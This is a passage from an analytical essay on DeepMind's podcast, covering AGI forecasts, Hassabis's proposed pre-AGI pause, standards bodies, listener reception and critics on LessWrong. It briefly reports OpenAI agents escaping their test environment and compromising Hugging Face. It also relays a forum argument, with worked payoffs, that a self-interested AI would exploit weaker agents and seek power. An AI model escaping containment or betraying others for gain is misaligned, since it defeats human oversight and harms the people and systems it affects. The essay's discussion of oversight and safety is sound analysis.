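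Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs "an enormous amount of research". He likes the approach because very little human data could guide a vast amount of learning. This also makes it risky, since a small mistake in the guidance could affect everything the system learns.

### Values, misuse and a shorter timetable

Hassabis discusses the choice of goals in the final episode, DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022). He says a general AI will need a "value system". If its main goal is to keep humans happy, for example, someone has to decide "which set of humans", what happiness means and how much the side effects matter. He wants philosophers, psychologists and sociologists to help.

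Even if they agreed on an answer, engineers might still fail to build a system that acts on it. In 2023 Patel pressed Legg on how anyone can be sure which ethical code a capable AI will follow, since it will understand many, including terrible ones. Legg replied that developers should specify the principles and then check the system's reasoning as it makes decisions. In the December 2025 episode he added that they also have to check that this reasoning reflects what the system is really trying to do.

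When Fry asks Hassabis what worries him, he names what people will do with AI "on the way to AGI". He thinks a very good outcome is plausible, with cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's, a new source of clean energy and eventually "radical abundance". Since then he has put more public emphasis on risks from the systems themselves. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers will need strong safeguards to keep control of AI that improves itself, and that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology".

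He also tells Fry in 2022 that society is not ready for AGI, and that the podcast is partly meant to help. At the time he thought AGI might come in "the next decade or two", so he expected to have a while to prepare people. Hassabis's later forecasts in this table come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that October.

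| Date | Who | Forecast | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Legg | Even odds of AGI | By about 2030 |
| March 2022 | Hassabis | AGI in a decade or two | 2032 to 2042 |
| 2023 | Legg | Even odds of AGI | By 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg | Even odds of minimal AGI | By 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg | Full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI | 2031 to 2034, if minimal AGI comes in 2028 |
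| April 2026 | Hassabis | AGI very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

In 2022 Hassabis was more cautious than Legg. But in December 2025 Legg forecast a later date for full AGI than Hassabis now gives for AGI, even though Hassabis's definition is closer to Legg's full version because it requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Legg may have changed his view during 2026.

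In Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)*, from December 2025, Hassabis tells Fry that the change AI brings will probably be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, taking about a decade instead of a century. If he is right, society has far less time to prepare than he suggested in 2022.

### The pause

Near the end of the 2022 interview, Fry asks whether DeepMind has a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," Hassabis replies. He imagines a "gray zone" shortly before AGI when it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and study them in minute detail. Researchers might even find the proofs of a system's limits that he had hoped for in 2019. He would ask the world's best scientists to help, like the superheroes in *The Avengers*, and says he has already talked to the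 mathematician Terence Tao about it. He calls this "more pressing" than the Riemann hypothesis, which he says Tao might be working on.

The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

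Hassabis's plan depends on recognising the gray zone when it comes. He tells Fry he would look for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, or an AI that chooses its own problem to solve. The Riemann proof is at least close to the first of these, although a human mathematician also worked on it, and it has not led to a general pause. Developers have to judge for themselves whether such signs have appeared, and each has a reason to decide that the right moment is still ahead. Firm thresholds would help, but when Patel asked about them in 2023, Legg said they were sensible but "quite hard" to write down.

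The proof also shows that AI could do a lot of the mathematics in Hassabis's plan. The harder part is deciding what to prove. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis is an exact statement, but nobody has stated exactly what it means for an AI to be safe in the outside world. Legg has lower expectations than Hassabis had in 2022. In the December 2025 episode he says that "100% reliability is not a thing", and compares AI to surgery, which no honest surgeon would call completely safe. He wants developers to test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and withdraw them if they fail too often.

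A pause also requires a company that can stop. DeepMind belongs to Google, so Hassabis might not have been able to make that decision alone. OpenAI did stop some of its work in August 2026, after its AI agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the pause was only partial, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early the next month. Hassabis was proposing a much broader pause that would start before any accident.

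### Getting everyone to stop

The greatest difficulty is that a developer who stops alone may fall behind. Hassabis made this argument in 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He told Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, that only the people who signed would stop and nobody would be monitoring them, whereas "you need the whole world to pause, including China". He also worried that computer chips would keep improving during a long pause, so many more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems when it ended.

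These are strong objections to the 2023 letter, and most of them apply to his own plan from the year before. A pause close to AGI would need the same participants and monitoring, and chips would improve during it too. His plan does have one advantage, because he had a use for the time. A pause that produces better ways of checking AI systems might be worth some extra competition afterwards.

Hassabis still supports a pause if everyone takes part. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate one if every company and country joined. "I think so," he said, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he would prefer to go more slowly, but he said it was very hard to make an agreement enforceable.

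In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that could help with this. The industry would provide most of its funding and the government would oversee it, as with the body that regulates stockbrokers. Developers of the most capable models would at first submit them voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

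Hassabis's competitors, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, supported the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Later that month, employees of several rival companies asked Washington to support international tools for pacing AI development, though Fortune (2026) reported that they were not asking any company to slow down yet.

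This plan is more practical than the one he described to Fry, because competitors would not have to rely only on each other. But testing a model before release does not stop a company from training it or using it internally, and a Chinese developer could stay out of the American market and keep building its models. Hassabis also doesn't say what test result would justify a slowdown, or whether a company could refuse to take part. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that regulating a technology before people understand it leads to bad rules, and that bad rules are worse than none. If AGI is two or three years away, governments may have to write the rules for a pause before they understand the technology.

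## How listeners and critics received it

DeepMind promoted season 2 in January 2022 as the return of a "chart-topping" podcast, but didn't name the chart in the trailer or in the press release that Podnews reprinted. Apple Podcasts ranks shows in more than 170 countries and regions, with separate charts for subjects such as science, so a podcast can come first in one subject in one country for a day. The claim could easily be true, but it doesn't show how many people were listening.

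The chart positions that are easy to check date from long after the first two seasons. Over ten days in June 2026, the podcast ranked between 33rd and 70th on Apple's British science chart, according to MyPodcastData. That is respectable for a show that hadn't released an episode for three months, but it doesn't show how the podcast ranked in 2019 or 2022.

In a later trailer for season 1, DeepMind wrote that Apple had selected the series as "New and Noteworthy", a list of recent shows that Apple's editors recommend, and called the season "award-nominated". The nomination was probably for a British Podcast Award. RadioToday's *Nominations revealed for British Podcast Awards 2020* (2020) lists the series among six nominees for best branded podcast, alongside shows from Penguin, Rough Guides and the charity Marie Curie. It was not among the three shows named for that category in the results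 published by the British Podcast Awards (2020).

Season 2 did better. The Lovie Awards, for European work on the internet, list it as a 2022 winner for best branded podcast, apparently with both gold and the public vote prize. A podcast for the robot maker ABB also appears to have won gold. The Webby Awards then nominated the series in two categories, "technology" and "science and education", where it competed with unbranded podcasts as well. DeepMind entered the series for both awards itself. The results are good evidence that Whistledown and Fry made an attractive programme, but a prize for branded podcasts is not evidence that it covered DeepMind fairly.

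### Who leaves a rating

Listeners rated the podcast highly, with an average of 4.8 out of 5 from 816 ratings, according to the podcast statistics service Chartable. The newest episode on Chartable's page was from March 2022 and the newest review from March 2024, so the average reflects only the first two seasons. Podnews gives a later average of 4.9 from 1,563 ratings on four platforms, but that covers the whole run, including the interviews that began in 2024.

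The show's average rating of 4.8 means that at most about one rater in twenty gave it a single star. But most people never rate a podcast, and those who do have usually stayed with it, so the average can be high even if many listeners disliked the show. Suppose 10,000 people try a show and 4,000 of them dislike it. If 8% of the people who like it leave five stars and 0.5% of the others leave two stars, the average is still almost 4.9. People who distrust a company's podcast about itself may not even start it. DeepMind's episode notes also ask for a review "if you enjoyed this episode", which is normal for a podcast but doesn't encourage critical reviews.

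In April 2024, before the third season, Apple's page for the podcast displayed three written reviews, all favourable. One listener had finished both seasons in a couple of weeks, found Fry's explanations clear even while driving, and was looking forward to a third. Another Apple Podcasts reviewer from the same period praised season 2 but hoped that future seasons would "branch out to other labs". DeepMind had asked listeners in 2019 whether they wanted this.

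A week after season 1 ended, a British listener wrote on Apple Podcasts, in a review copied by Chartable, that they had been "skeptical about AI for ages" but that bingeing on the series had "transformed" their views. Fry described a similar change in herself in the final episode. The listener's change of view was a success for a series that set out to explain AI, and also what a company would hope for when it pays for a podcast. It is unclear from the review whether the listener had learned how AI works or had simply come to like the people who build it.

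One listener complained on Apple Podcasts that DeepMind exaggerates its importance and gives too little credit to the researchers whose work it builds on. Another had hoped for more technical detail and wrote that the company "gives nothing away". But a Chartable reviewer who had followed DeepMind for years thought the first four episodes struck a good balance between experts and beginners. The complaint about credit is more serious than the one about detail, because listeners can find technical detail elsewhere but beginners have no way to notice whose work is missing.

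### A mathematician's review

Newspaper and radio reviews of either season are hard to find, and professional critics seem to have paid the series little attention. The fullest published review is by the mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quinones, who wrote about season 1 on the AMS blog in October 2019. She most enjoyed the analogies between AI and human experience, and thought the series was a great way to make AI research more accessible. She also liked the reading lists.

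Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, offers one of the analogies. Brain activity suggests that people learn partly by replaying memories, and DeepMind's Atari program did something similar. It stored its past moves with their results and repeatedly trained on random batches of them. This let it learn from the same experience several times and kept it from focusing only on the most recent events. The analogy is good because it compares how the two learn.

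Rivera-Quinones doesn't criticise the series or discuss who paid for it. Most of the post summarises her three favourite episodes, including the one on ethics, and she repeats their claims without checking them. For example, she writes that data centres use 3% of the world's energy. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity in 2018, which is a much smaller share of its total energy. The review is useful evidence that a mathematically trained listener found the series clear and enjoyable, but not that the series was accurate.

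### The argument on LessWrong

The most critical discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022) consists mainly of quotations from two season 2 episodes, "The road to AGI" and "The promise of AI". It was meant for people who didn't want to listen to the full episodes, so some commenters may have judged the five-hour series from a few minutes of it.

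The first worry was about David Silver's remark to Fry that it would be fine for future AIs to pursue many different goals. One commenter said Silver sounded as if he "wasn't at all thinking about the risk from misaligned AI" and wanted to create general intelligence whatever its values. Another made Bostrom's point that an AI trained on almost any reward could end up seeking power. In 2025, a commenter welcomed the change in Silver's position after he discussed human feedback with Fry in a later episode.

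A third person asked whether kindness to other sentient beings might also emerge from almost any goal, and wondered what people at DeepMind would think. Someone replied that an agent would cooperate only until it knew enough about the others to profit from betraying them.

For example, suppose two agents each earn 3 points per round while they cooperate. If one betrays the other, it earns 5 points that round, but the other then stops cooperating and both earn 1 point per round afterward. With ten rounds left, an agent earns 30 points by cooperating throughout and 14 by betraying immediately. But if the other agent can't retaliate or leave, the betrayer earns 5 points every round, or 50 in all. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore cooperate with its equals and exploit weaker agents.

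DeepMind had some evidence on this from a 2017 experiment by Joel Leibo and colleagues. The reading list for "Better together", the season 2 episode on cooperation, links to the company's post about it. Two agents collected apples, and each could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks, which could learn more complicated strategies, fired more often. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, agents with larger networks cooperated more. These were very simple agents, but the more capable ones were better at whatever the game rewarded, and the results give no sign of a general drive towards kindness.

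The other main target of criticism was Hassabis's idea of pausing in a "gray zone" before AGI. One commenter asked whether he meant a pause by the whole world or only by DeepMind, and how he could be sure that his warning signs would appear early enough. The commenter also asked why, if the problem was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, the world's best mathematicians should wait to work on it until AI started to feel strange. Hassabis thought AGI might be only a decade away, and an early start would also get some of the work done even if most of the mathematicians never joined.

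The last question is the best in the thread. Mathematicians don't need a finished AGI to work out what "safe" should mean, or to develop methods of proof on smaller systems, though Hassabis could reply that nobody can prove much about a system that doesn't exist yet, and that DeepMind already had people working on safety. If this work could take decades, waiting for the gray zone uses up the time when it would be easiest to do without pressure.

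### Whether DeepMind could overrule Google

Another commenter doubted that a pause would be Hassabis's decision, and mentioned a committee that was supposed to control DeepMind's most powerful technology. Hal Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* that the founders had signed an agreement with Google at the time of the sale, giving an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The commenter suspected that the board was a rubber stamp and predicted that Google would ignore it once serious money was at stake.

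The commenter drew a comparison with WhatsApp, whose founders sold it to Facebook on the understanding that it would stay free of advertising. The commenter wrote that by 2022 it had carried adverts for a long time, but they didn't appear in the app until June 2025, years after both founders had left. The example therefore supports the argument better now than it did then.

In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's founders had suggested a legal structure like a non-profit's, partly because they thought one company should not control such powerful AI. DeepMind also depended on its parent for money. Its accounts show that its 2020 revenue of £826 million came from work for other companies in the same group. So when Hassabis told Fry ten months after the *Journal*'s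 report that DeepMind might pause, he was describing something its owner could refuse to allow. Neither he nor Fry mentions Google in the exchange quoted on LessWrong.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI. The sceptical commenter wrote later in the thread that Pichai had "unceremoniously liquidated" both laboratories, and that the combined laboratory would probably have to focus more on products.

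The commenter's prediction about products was right, as the Gemini models show, but "liquidated" is too strong. Hassabis became head of the merged laboratory, with more researchers and computing power than before, and probably more influence within Google. But influence over a company's AI strategy is different from the power to stop it. The merger made DeepMind central to Google's business, so a pause would now harm that business far more than it would have in 2022. The commenter was almost certainly right that DeepMind could not have paused against Google's wishes.

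The podcast still deserves some credit. No half-hour introduction could have settled how to align an AGI or govern Google, and Fry's question about a pause gave critics an answer from the chief executive to quote and criticize. But asking who would make the decision would have taken less than a minute, and listeners would have learned more about the plan from the answer than they did from the comparison with the Avengers.

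### The Royal Free and Suleyman

Two subjects close to season 1 were awkward for DeepMind. The first was its work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. From 2015 the trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to help it build and test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told patients how it would use their records. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data.

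The Royal Free case would have suited "Out of the lab", the episode on AI in hospitals. In the notes reproduced by MyPodcastData, DeepMind promises a discussion of obstacles to using AI "effectively, safely and fairly", and links to three items on its partnership with Moorfields, the eye hospital. The Royal Free doesn't appear in those notes or in the notes for "AI for everyone", the ethics episode. Fry may have raised the case on air, since the notes only summarise each episode. If she didn't, it was a serious omission, because few examples could have better shown beginners how a useful medical project can go wrong.

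The second subject was Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who had led DeepMind's health work. On 21 August 2019, the day after the first four episodes came out, Bloomberg reported that he was on leave. DeepMind said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had investigated complaints that he bullied staff, and he apologised for his management style. His leave doesn't appear in the notes for the Hassabis interview, which was released four weeks after Bloomberg's story. This omission is easier to excuse, because DeepMind had been working on the series for a year and a beginner's guide to AI doesn't need to cover a dispute about one manager.

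### The interviews since 2024

The podcast returned in August 2024 after a gap of more than two years. Most episodes are now longer, filmed conversations with one or two guests rather than documentaries. The credits still include the line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". By March 2025 the company had changed "award-nominated" to "award-winning" in its Apple Podcasts description, where it also promised "No hype. No spin". One American listener disagreed early in 2026, giving the show four stars under the title "Press releases", according to Rephonic, another podcast statistics service.

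The new format allowed a whole episode on safety, which the first two seasons lacked. In "AI Safety...Ok Doomer", released on 28 August 2024, Fry talks for 38 minutes to Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, about alignment and preventing threats to human existence. The episode notes recommend the company's Frontier Safety Framework, published that May. It sets out levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. The company aimed to test for these levels each time the effective computing power behind its models grew sixfold. The framework is more definite than the warning signs Hassabis gave Fry in 2022, although the company still judges its own models.

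Longer interviews give Fry more time to press a guest, as she did when she asked Silver about a resting heart rate of zero. But the documentary format let listeners hear two experts disagree. In 2022 Fry could take Raia Hadsell's doubts about reward to Silver, whereas with one guest in the studio she has to raise any objection herself.

The podcast was still running in late 2026. Moon FM lists three episodes from that November. The last, on the 24th, featured the neuroscience researchers Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld. In it, Fry asks how AI can help people understand the brain, returning to the subject of the first episode, which was partly about how the brain could help people build AI.
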